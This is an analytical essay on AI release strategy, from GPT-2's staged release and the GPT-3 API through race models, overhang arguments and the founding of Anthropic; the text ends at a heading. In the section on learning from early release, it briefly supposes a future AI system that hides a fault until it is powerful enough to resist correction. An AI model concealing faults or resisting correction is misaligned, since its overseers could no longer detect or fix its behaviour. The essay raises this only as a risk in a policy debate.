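Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. But the risk also depends on how often a model produces usable text, which the score did not measure. A model that did so more often would save an abuser the work of sorting through bad samples.

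In an earlier Cornell test, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would, so the test measured what GPT-2 could do with human help, not the quality of its average output.

OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but most of the articles it flagged could still be human-written. If 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written and the detector also flagged 5% of the human-written ones, it would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones, so only 16% of the flags would be correct. With 99.9% accuracy on both kinds of text, the figure would rise to about 91%. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. It also found that text from larger models was harder to recognise and that anyone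 could lower the detector's accuracy further by fine-tuning a model.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. They showed that extremists could use the model this way, but not that any had. OpenAI had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while conceding that it could not know of every threat.

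### Was it a publicity stunt?

Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. They also complained that it was shutting out the researchers best placed to check its claims and find the model's faults.

Some circumstantial evidence supports the charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity. It had picked its published samples by hand, as it acknowledged in a footnote. It created its for-profit company the following month, so a reputation for building alarmingly good models would have helped it with investors. But OpenAI had said in its charter almost a year earlier that safety concerns would probably lead it to publish less. It also eventually gave the model away, which would have been an odd way to profit from the attention. OpenAI may well have been both worried about misuse and pleased with the coverage.

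The complaint about access was stronger. OpenAI responded by publishing hundreds of thousands of sample texts and letting Cornell, Middlebury, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin study the full model before its release. But OpenAI chose these examiners itself, and everyone else had to wait or train a copy. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model, because researchers may otherwise worry about losing access if they write a critical report.

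*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the staged release of GPT-2 caused debate, but that others still recommend the approach. The stages have no standard length, and useful research on social effects can take weeks, months or years.

### What nine quiet months could show

The lack of observed misuse is weakest as evidence about the full GPT-2, the model OpenAI was most worried about, because that model became public only at the end of the nine months. The version with 774 million parameters had by then been available for less than three months.

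At least three explanations could account for why so little misuse of GPT-2 was observed. The model may have been too unreliable to be worth abusing, OpenAI's delay in releasing it may have deterred people, or people may have abused it without anyone noticing. The third is possible because nobody could monitor how people used downloaded copies, and detectors were poor at recognising the model's text. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as models grew more coherent, which favours the first explanation but does not rule out the others.

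The experience with GPT-2 counts against the fear that publishing even a modest model would quickly flood the internet with obvious fakes, but it offers little reassurance about the far more capable GPT-3.

Much of the misuse OpenAI feared in 2019 eventually happened, but with far better models, so it does not show that GPT-2 itself was dangerous. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to romance scams, fake law firms and influence operations, one of which tried to smear Japan's first woman prime minister, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers using ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and sounded more like a native speaker's.

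### Three reasons for an API

OpenAI could ban those accounts because it runs ChatGPT on its own computers. It had started giving customers access this way in June 2020, when it launched its first commercial product, an API for GPT-3. Customers could prompt the model without changing it or train it further on their own data.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Many of its models were too large and expensive for anyone except big companies to run. And OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the API. A year earlier, it had been unsure about commercial products, but it now described them as one way to make sure it had enough money to succeed.

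The point about size was valid. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes. Nvidia's V100, the processor in the supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI, holds at most 32, so a customer would have needed at least 11 just to load the model. That was a reason to offer an API, but not to withhold the parameters. OpenAI could have also released them, and other companies could then have run GPT-3 for customers who lacked the hardware.

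Ben Cottier later estimated how much money such independence could save in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study of how GPT-3 and similar models spread. Running BLOOM, a free model of about the same size, for 24 hours would cost roughly $240 and produce 150 million English words, which would cost about $4,000 to buy from OpenAI. But running it would require someone like a top computer science graduate to work on it for three months. Small businesses without such a person were better off using the API, though a well-organised propagandist might have been better off running BLOOM.

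The case for keeping GPT-3's parameters private depended on revenue and control over misuse. Both reasons supported the same policy in 2020, so it is hard to tell how much each counted. In 2022 other groups published comparable models, and withholding GPT-3 no longer did much to keep such technology away from abusers, but OpenAI still did not publish it. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI had cited the ease of replication as grounds for releasing more of GPT-2. The commercial motive explains this difference better than the safety motive does, though OpenAI also said it wanted to learn from watching how people used its models.

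### How OpenAI controlled access

The API began as a private beta, a trial open only to people OpenAI accepted. Early users included Reddit, the study website Quizlet and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. Tens of thousands of others applied.

Developers had to pass a further review before offering a product to the public. OpenAI asked who would use the application, how risky it was, how much freedom it gave users and how the developer would deal with misuse. It was most wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. Developers could make approval more likely by having a person check the output, filtering it, limiting its length or keeping the model to one topic. OpenAI said it would end access for harassment, deliberate deception, radicalisation, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

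These rules limited sales as well as misuse, because OpenAI turned away or delayed people who were willing to pay. This is some evidence that it took the risks seriously, although a company with limited computing capacity might have needed a waiting list anyway.

Shevlane (2022) made the general case for this approach in *Structured Access*. A developer can allow safe uses and block dangerous ones only if users can't get round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the model, and the restrictions are easier to enforce through a cloud service than on distributed copies. The developer also has to keep the model's parameters secure. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the parameters later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

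A developer that can stop abuse may still fail to notice it. Spammers used a program called AkiraBot with a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to write individual messages that got past the spam filters of 80,000 websites. OODA Loop reported that the spamming continued for four months before the security firm SentinelOne told OpenAI, which then closed the account.

### The misuse that OpenAI actually found

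By March 2022 OpenAI had caught "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3, as it reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). It had prepared mainly for influence operations and misleading political content, but it also found people using it to advertise dubious medical products and act out racist fantasies.

OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers as a safeguard, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. When it relaxed the limit for a few customers, it found that such restrictions had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts that spread or promote misleading material might be the greater danger.

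OpenAI also admitted mistakes. It had thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project while building it, so it removed less toxic material from the training text than it might have for a product. It was slow to act on some abuse because it had no clear policy. Existing academic tests were of limited use because they often did not reflect the problems it saw in practice.

Some safety work proved commercially valuable. OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, for research on aligning AI with human intentions, and customers overwhelmingly preferred it. Limits on the number of requests, meant to deter spammers, also helped customers control their bills. OpenAI warned that safety and profit would not always coincide, since more powerful models might take longer to test.

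GPT-3 was more capable than GPT-2, but OpenAI could also see what people asked it to write, which it could never do with downloaded copies of GPT-2. The hundreds of cases therefore don't show that GPT-3 was far more dangerous. The number also leaves out anyone OpenAI failed to catch, and OpenAI published no total number of users for comparison. OpenAI was confident enough in its ability to catch abuse that it had recently abolished the waiting list.

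The report therefore supports OpenAI's claim that it learned things from real use that research alone would have missed, but it does not show how many people need access for a developer to learn them.

### Microsoft's licence

On 22 September 2020 OpenAI announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft "for their own products and services". OpenAI (2020) linked the agreement to the previous year's partnership and said that other customers could use the API as before.

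The licence gave Microsoft more than an ordinary API account, because Microsoft could build GPT-3 into its own software and offer it to its own customers. Microsoft described the licence as exclusive, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether it had handed over the model's parameters. According to Neuron Makers, an online history, Microsoft licensed the underlying model while the public got only an API.

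OpenAI's arguments for the API apply less well to this deal. Microsoft had no trouble running large models, and OpenAI could not cut off its main investor's access as easily as a spammer's. The licence was, however, consistent with the plan OpenAI had announced with Microsoft's investment in 2019.

### How rivals reacted

The GPT-3 paper got a cool reception partly because of how OpenAI wrote and released it. Gwern noted that the company published it with no blog post or press campaign, and Shevlane found in his Oxford thesis, *The artefacts of intelligence*, that OpenAI had delayed the paper and written it to avoid hype. Interest grew rapidly once people began posting examples from the API on Twitter.

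In *Empire of AI*, Hao writes that researchers at Google were shocked that OpenAI had overtaken them with the transformer, which Google had invented. Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, urged colleagues to combine their computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT frightened them.

Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo in favour of scaling up language models. He told Cottier that colleagues had begun this work before GPT-3, which then added "an organizational push". GPT-3 led DeepMind to give the work more resources.

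Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, asked for similar resources, but the leadership turned them down, so they gathered what computing power they could. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added large language models to their research without abandoning other projects.

### How long it took to copy GPT-3

According to Cottier's study, DeepMind produced Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not publish it for another year. By his count, it took 23 months for anyone to reproduce GPT-3 itself. Meta did so with OPT-175B, released in May 2022, which scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. Meta let approved researchers download it. BLOOM, which anyone could download, followed that summer.

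The table gives Cottier's estimates, with the ranges in which he was 90% confident.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5 million to $33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million) |
| Compute including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15 million to $130 million) | $6 million ($4 million to $10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

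His central figure for GPT-3's final run is higher than the estimate from rental prices above, though the ranges overlap. Costs fell by a factor of about seven or eight in two years, partly because Nvidia's next generation of processors was up to six times as efficient. Other developers had also published useful tools, and Meta used the code that Nvidia had written for its 8.3-billion-parameter model, which Nvidia had based on GPT-2.

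The main obstacle was still getting enough compute, followed by finding engineers who knew how to train models of this size. Cottier thought a team with $10 million for compute would need only about four people with two years' relevant experience between them. A team with $2 million could make few mistakes, and only three to seven laboratories in the world had the staff and hardware to succeed on that budget.

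EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, tried to replicate GPT-3 using processors that a cloud company provided for free. It failed, but published a model with 20 billion parameters. Cottier estimated that the training settings in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper saved the group about a month.

Several groups had reproduced GPT-2 within six months, so withholding a model seems to delay replication for longer when training is more expensive. This comparison rests on only two models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, but it makes sense because the methods were largely public and few organisations could pay for the compute.

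### The paper, the product and ChatGPT

Google and DeepMind had enough money and engineers, but Cottier concluded that they had not realised that such models were useful and improved predictably with scale. OpenAI's papers showed this. Some researchers who worried about advanced AI therefore thought the GPT-3 paper was more dangerous than the model, since any rich laboratory could act on the paper's main lesson.

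He estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, nobody else would have made either discovery for another six months, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 months. But he ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities, which came mostly from the API, as the biggest factor speeding up imitation, ahead of donated computing power and free software.

The evidence does not clearly separate the influence of the papers from that of the API. The papers explained what to build, and people could see from the API that it was worth building. Researchers also took inside knowledge with them when they changed jobs, as Irving had. Cottier said he could not tell which of these had prompted DeepMind and Google to act. Many of his figures are estimates based on a handful of models and about 30 interviews or email exchanges.

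Neither the paper nor the API set off the large spending that came later. Gwern predicted in 2020 that GPT-3 would not start an arms race, and for two years he was roughly right. Rivals trained at least nine comparable models in that time, and Google's PaLM used about eight times GPT-3's compute. But these were research projects that cost millions of dollars, not company-wide changes in strategy.

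According to Hao, companies and investors began funding scaling without reservation only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google then merged its two main AI laboratories, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, regretted having held back. A Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody in China would have given a team $1 billion for such a technology before seeing what it was for.

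## Why did people who agreed about scaling disagree about release?

People who expected larger models to be more capable disagreed about how fast to train them and how soon to release them.

| Who | How fast to train larger models | How fast to release them |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei at OpenAI, 2019–2020 | As fast as possible | Slowly |
| Sam Altman, 2023 | Fast | Step by step, as each model is ready |
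| Critics of the laboratories among AI safety researchers | Slowly, or not for now | Slowly |
| Effective accelerationists | As fast as possible | As fast as possible |
| Critics of large language models | Only after weighing the costs | A later question |

We know Amodei's position from Karen Hao's reporting, not from anything he published at the time. After GPT-2, she writes, he argued inside OpenAI that the company should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. Altman agreed that the dangers OpenAI had warned about were no reason to stop scaling. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI*, Hao describes Amodei as wanting to speed up the development of AI but hold back its adoption.

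Altman set out his position in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), a few months after ChatGPT launched. He wanted OpenAI to release a series of increasingly powerful systems so that the company and everyone else could learn from using them. He expected OpenAI to become more cautious as the systems approached AGI, and wrote that it would change its plans significantly if the balance of benefits and harms shifted.

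Amodei's and Altman's positions on release are closer than they look. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, later argued that the staged release of GPT-2 was already a form of iterative deployment, as The Decoder reported. That release was gradual and slow. Much of the disagreement between the two men was therefore about how long to wait between steps.

Critics who wanted to slow both training and release included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI that is smarter than people. He commented on a draft of Altman's essay and thought that advancing AI capabilities was bad for everyone. If that work stopped, he wrote, researchers would have many years of safety work to catch up on. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping oil but promises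 to handle climate change superbly later. He worried that such a company would wait for final proof of the crisis and never get it.

Effective accelerationism began largely as a joke mocking people who worried about AI, according to Hao, but its followers came to see rapid technological progress as a moral duty.

### Why agreement about scaling raised the stakes

Suppose p is the probability that the next model will have some powerful new ability. V is the value of releasing such a model now instead of later, and H is the expected harm of doing so. Early release is then worth p × (V − H).

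Someone who puts V at 3 and H at 2, in arbitrary units, values early release at 0.1 if p is 10%. A colleague who puts V at 2 and H at 3 values it at −0.1. If both become convinced of the scaling hypothesis and raise p to 90%, their estimates become 0.9 and −0.9. They agree about p throughout, but the gap between their estimates grows from 0.2 to 1.8.

Someone who expects scaling to stall can treat a release as an ordinary product decision, because they expect the next model to be neither very dangerous nor very valuable. Someone who expects scaling to continue has to take both possibilities seriously before the model exists. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. It expected both the benefits and the dangers of superintelligence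 to exceed those of earlier technologies, so the same forecast could attract investors and alarm safety researchers.

Scaling laws made such forecasts more credible, even though they covered only a model's loss and not its abilities.

### Would a lead buy time for safety work?

Amodei's case for training fast and releasing slowly, as Hao reports it, can be set out like this:

- Several laboratories will eventually build very capable models.
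- A laboratory that is ahead can delay release and study its model without a rival overtaking it.
- A laboratory that cares about safety will use the time well.
- Such a laboratory should therefore scale up as fast as it can and hold its models back.

He also wanted a capable language model for the research itself. He told Hao in 2019 that he hoped for one strong enough to have "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Some of his colleagues thought that increasing model size more gradually would be more measured, scientific and predictable.

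The argument depends on how long the lead lasts. By Ben Cottier's count, DeepMind overtook GPT-3 seven months after the paper appeared. OpenAI's actual lead was longer because it had finished training the model before publishing the paper, but it opened the API within weeks of publication. After that, it could no longer use the rest of its lead to study the model privately.

Publication also helped shorten OpenAI's lead, and Amodei had co-written the papers that showed rivals what to build. Greater secrecy might have preserved the lead for longer, but it would have made OpenAI's safety work harder for outsiders to check. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy and so make the risks harder to debate publicly.

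The plan also required the people who trained the model to control when the company released it. Amodei ran the GPT-3 project but did not have the final say over its release, and this later became part of a personal conflict with Altman.

Even a successful delay in release protects people only from dangers that begin when a model is released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of competing AI companies, assumes that new capabilities generate profit and risk only after a company deploys them. If so, a laboratory can train quickly and still keep the public safe by waiting to deploy. But if an AI model can cause harm during testing, or if someone steals its parameters, delaying release does not give the protection that slower training would.

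### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, calculated how much safety competing teams would give up to win. In their model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

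The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team can easily win by cutting corners when µ is low, while capability matters more when µ is high.

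Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. One example has two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2.

If neither team knows any capabilities, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/2. Winning is worth s more than losing, so the team gains εs/2. But it also adds a risk of disaster of ε to the half of cases it would already have won, which reduces its expected value by ε/2. The gain never exceeds the loss, because s is at most 1. Both teams therefore choose complete safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

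If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that number. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the weaker team knows the distance Δ by which it trails. To draw level with a leader whose safety is s, it must lower its own safety to s − Δ. At e = 1, a rival's success is worth nothing to the weaker team, so it loses nothing by trying. The leader can discourage it only by lowering its own safety to Δ, where the weaker team would need zero safety just to draw level. A lead of 0.5 therefore means a 50% risk of disaster, and only a lead of at least 1 allows complete safety. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

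The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for three kinds of race, all with µ = 2:

| Race | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk rises with the number of teams and with their enmity. More surprisingly, the race is also more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities than when they know neither, though there are exceptions when enmity is low and capability matters little. For two teams with enmity (e) and the importance of capability (µ) both at 0.5, the risk is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, 78% if each knows only its own, and 67% if all capabilities are public.

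In 2013 the researchers thought that real AI teams were close to the case of complete ignorance. Teams knew their own resources, but nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. A scaling law reduces that ignorance because a laboratory can estimate its next model's loss from its compute budget, and can guess at a rival's from the rival's spending and published results. If the 2013 model is right, OpenAI could make a race more dangerous just by showing convincingly that scaling worked, without releasing any parameters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues similarly that when countries compete to build superintelligence, certainty about what it takes might encourage a confident front-runner to race, whereas uncertainty means that neither side can be sure of winning.

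The model supports part of Amodei's reasoning, because a team with a large lead can take more safety precautions without falling behind. But imitation also matters, because a laboratory that attracts new competitors is likely to end up with a smaller lead. With µ = 2, the average gap between the best team and the next is 2/3 in a race between two teams and 1/3 with five.

A laboratory may use its lead to be careful, while its rivals, now behind, may respond by taking more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development in a game that lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each additional round. The paper reports that falling behind drove the unsafe choices.

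The model of Armstrong and colleagues makes strong assumptions. The race has one winner, and the teams choose their safety levels only once. Extra safety always slows a team down, although OpenAI found with InstructGPT that customers could prefer the product of safety research. Every team gets 0 after a disaster, so, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, a disaster hurts them all equally. A company that expected to escape the worst consequences would have even less reason to be careful. The model's percentages are useful for comparing races, but not as estimates of real danger.

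### Learning from early release

Altman argued for releasing models step by step because it was hard to plan for AI in advance. Most expert predictions had been wrong, he wrote, so companies and governments had to learn from real use. Mistakes would also do less harm while systems were weak. Regular releases would give people time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulations before the stakes became too high. He hoped to avoid situations in which developers have only one chance to get things right.

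OpenAI found unexpected kinds of misuse with GPT-3, which supports the first part of this argument. It is less clear that lessons from weak systems will apply to strong ones. Soares did not expect continuous deployment to smooth out the sharp change he predicted, or to solve the problems that allow only one attempt. Developers can correct faults that users report, but years of experience with chatbots may not prepare them for a later system that hides a fault until it is powerful enough to resist correction. Soares also pointed out that developers can learn from existing systems in other ways, such as studying their internal workings.

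Early release can also attract competitors. In autumn 2020 a LessWrong user asked, in *How should OpenAI communicate about the commercial performances of the GPT-3 API?*, whether advertising the API's success would encourage others to invest in large models. After ChatGPT, a commenter in the forum discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* wrote that its release had greatly accelerated the race and made coordination harder. Altman listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment.

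In 2023, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, tried to estimate how much ChatGPT had sped up AI development. Christiano had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Habryka thought that RLHF was largely responsible for ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He put total AI investment for 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so this was an increase of 2% to 5%.

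Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Allowing for other effects, he estimated that the ChatGPT release had brought it forward by one to four weeks. He argued that people had underestimated language models and would have realised this anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks because he expected more of the new money to go directly into AGI research.

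Both men were guessing, and both estimates are short compared with the years society might need to adapt. If only the schedule mattered, a few weeks could be worth giving up for a public warning about what AI could do. But Habryka was also worried about how many companies were joining the race, especially Google and Microsoft. This objection seems more serious, because a company that has reorganised itself around large models, as Google did after ChatGPT, will not leave the race after a few weeks.

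### Would waiting create an overhang?

Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", meaning that AGI arrives soon but progress from the first AGI to much more powerful successors is slow. He argued that if AGI arrived early, there would be less of an overhang, which is unused room for rapid progress, such as cheap hardware that nobody has yet applied to AI. With less spare compute to run or enlarge the first AGI, takeoff would be slower and people would have more time to solve safety problems.

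If the price of compute halves every two years and everybody stops training larger models for ten years, a laboratory that then restarts with its old budget can buy 32 times as much compute as before. The world gets five doublings at once instead of over a decade.

Room for growth can also come from money. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), Andy Jones estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in compute, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital projects. Any of them could afford $1 billion for a project a hundred times larger, and he expected such projects within months. Nine months later, Jones admitted that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". The companies had the money, but persuading the people who controlled it to spend it was much harder than he had thought.

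Christiano used similar reasoning to defend his work on RLHF. If researchers avoided making models more useful, he argued, people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly. He preferred a world in which training a transformative system cost $10 billion to one in which it cost $1 billion. From $10 billion, a tenfold increase would bring the cost to $100 billion, which very few organisations could pay, whereas from $1 billion it would bring the cost to only $10 billion. He also expected most of the useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems that were close to being dangerous, so he considered extra years with weaker systems less valuable. Soares, who saw years of useful work to do on existing models, would value those extra years much more.

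This disagreement shows that the overhang argument needs the premise that the time gained during takeoff is worth more than the time lost before it. Without that premise, it does not follow that AGI should come early, even if an early AGI would lead to a slower takeoff and a slower takeoff is safer.

The argument also depends on spare hardware being a fixed stock that laboratories can use up, but demand for chips encourages manufacturers to make more. A commenter in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* asked why Altman was raising money for chip manufacturing if he worried about a compute overhang. A company that spends its revenue on more computing capacity may replace the room for growth it has used up, or even add to it. The largest technology companies' spending plans for 2026 seem to go beyond using up hardware that would otherwise have been idle. The argument still has some force,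 because a gradual rise in spending avoids an abrupt jump.

The hardware overhang argument is a better case for training models than for selling them, because a laboratory can use spare hardware to train a model that it never releases. Release reduces a different overhang, the gap between what models can already do and what the public knows about them. A free demonstration might narrow that gap as well as a product would.

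Those who want to slow everything down have to deal with overhangs too. A ban on large training runs would let cheap compute accumulate unless it also limited the supply of chips. In his essay, Altman suggested a milder measure, in which the most advanced laboratories would agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models.

### The case against building larger models by default

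All these arguments share the premise that somebody should eventually train larger models. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) questioned that premise in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asking of language models, "How big is too big?" The "stochastic parrot" of the title is a system that strings together likely sequences of words without reference to their meaning.

The researchers accepted that larger models had improved scores on many tasks, but noted that the results came from particular English benchmarks. They wanted developers, before building a model, to weigh its environmental impact and financial cost and to consider whether it fitted their research goals and the values of the people affected. They also recommended putting resources into carefully chosen and documented training text instead of "ingesting everything on the web", and encouraging research that did not depend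 on ever larger models.

Amodei's plan delayed only the release, so it did not address most of these concerns. A model kept inside a laboratory uses just as much electricity in training, and its developers may know just as little about the text it was trained on.

The recommendation on data has held up well, and OpenAI later admitted that it could have filtered GPT-3's training text more thoroughly. The cost-benefit test is harder to apply, because developers cannot reliably predict which abilities a larger model will have. A careful review in 2021 could easily have missed new dangers as well as the later gains in mathematics and programming. This difficulty therefore does not favour building the model, and it leaves open whether the people who want to build it or the people who object should have to make the case.

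Gebru was a co-director of Google's ethics team. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired her nine days before the conference accepted the paper, after she refused to take her name off it.

### Would someone else have done it anyway?

Supporters of scaling often add that restraint by one laboratory would achieve nothing, because another would soon build the same model and be no more careful with it. They conclude that a responsible laboratory may as well go ahead.

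Hao disputes that others would have acted soon, pointing out that rivals and investors held back until ChatGPT came out. She attributes OpenAI's earlier willingness to spend to its billionaire founders, its unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. Gwern similarly observed in August 2020 that, nearly three months after the GPT-3 paper, nobody had announced a comparable model even as large as Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had a tenth of GPT-3's parameters.

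Others on LessWrong replied that companies were already building larger models because they worked better, and that hardware was getting cheaper. They thought OpenAI was ahead by a few years at most. Gwern answered that a few years matter a great deal if AGI may be only about a decade away.

Cottier's estimate was shorter still, at about six months. He was estimating when other researchers would have learned that scaling worked if OpenAI had not published its papers, while Hao was asking when companies would spend billions on it, so the two views are compatible. At Google, which owned DeepMind, the spending came about two years after the research. The claim that someone else would have done it is therefore fairly strong for a model of GPT-3's size but much weaker for the rush of investment after ChatGPT.

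The claim also doesn't imply that any particular company should hurry. If a model will arrive at about the same time whatever one company does, the public gains little whether that company waits or hurries. To justify going first, the company has to show that it would handle the model better than its rivals would.

A laboratory that expects the others to go ahead may go ahead itself, which makes the expectation true. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) analysed this as a collective action problem, in which companies would all prefer lower risks but cannot achieve them by acting separately. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They thought the usual commercial reasons for making a safe product were weaker in AI, because customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex neural network is. AI products can also harm people who never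 bought them, just as faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as drivers, and the company may not have to pay for that harm.

They assumed being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but admitted this might be wrong. A company that enters a market later can benefit from the leader's research and will know more about customers and regulation. They also thought AI development might be a race to stay ahead, with no finishing line, unlike the race Armstrong and colleagues modelled.

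Askell and colleagues identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- The companies trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
- A company gains little by breaking ranks.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Confidence in scaling can make companies either more or less likely to cooperate to avoid a race. A company that is sure the next model will be valuable has more to gain by releasing it early and more to lose by waiting while others don't. But if the model is also likely to be dangerous, all the companies have more to lose from a race. They are therefore more likely to cooperate if they are as confident that the model will be dangerous as they are that it will sell.

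Askell and colleagues proposed, among other remedies, correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development and opening more of it to oversight. A company that wrongly believed a rival was about to overtake it could then slow down. But the same openness would also let other companies see how close they were to the leader, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues such knowledge usually increases the risk. They recognised that secrecy can make a race less dangerous but also makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement to stop racing.

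## How far did the disagreement cause the founding of Anthropic?

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and in 2021 he and other former employees founded Anthropic. Amodei rejects the common account that he left because OpenAI was selling its models too quickly. Journalists have since described years of quarrels over trust, power and credit, some of which began before OpenAI had a language model to sell.

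### Who left

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman said he looked forward to collaborating with them, and Amodei had told staff earlier that month that they all shared the goal of safe AGI.

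The departure seems to have been less cordial. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, by 龙 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026), summarises an account by Kevin Roose of The Atlantic, who interviewed more than 150 people. Near the end of a staff video call, OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, typed "I love you all" in the chat. Seven people then lost access to the call, their email and Slack accounts, and their laptops.

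CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) also puts the number of founders at seven. They were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Chris Olah. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of The Wall Street Journal, whose 2026 investigation also appeared in To Vima, write that nearly a dozen other employees left with the Amodeis.

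Four of the seven founders (Dario Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown) co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper, which had ten authors. The same four and Clark co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, which had 31. Benjamin Mann, the second author named on the GPT-3 paper, also joined Anthropic, and some accounts count him as a founder. OpenAI had lost several of the people who made the case for scaling. But Sutskever also believed in scaling, and he stayed at OpenAI, where he had set the research direction with Dario Amodei.

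At the same time, OpenAI put Mira Murati, who had led the launch of the API, in charge of research, product and partnerships, and made safety a key part of her job. She said that using the models in products would let OpenAI "gain experience with safe deployment". So the people leaving expected to do less product work, while OpenAI was tying its research and safety work more closely to products. This is good evidence that the two groups differed over products, because it dates from the time of the split. It is weaker evidence about why Amodei left, because companies rarely mention internal disputes when they announce a departure.

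### Amodei's explanation

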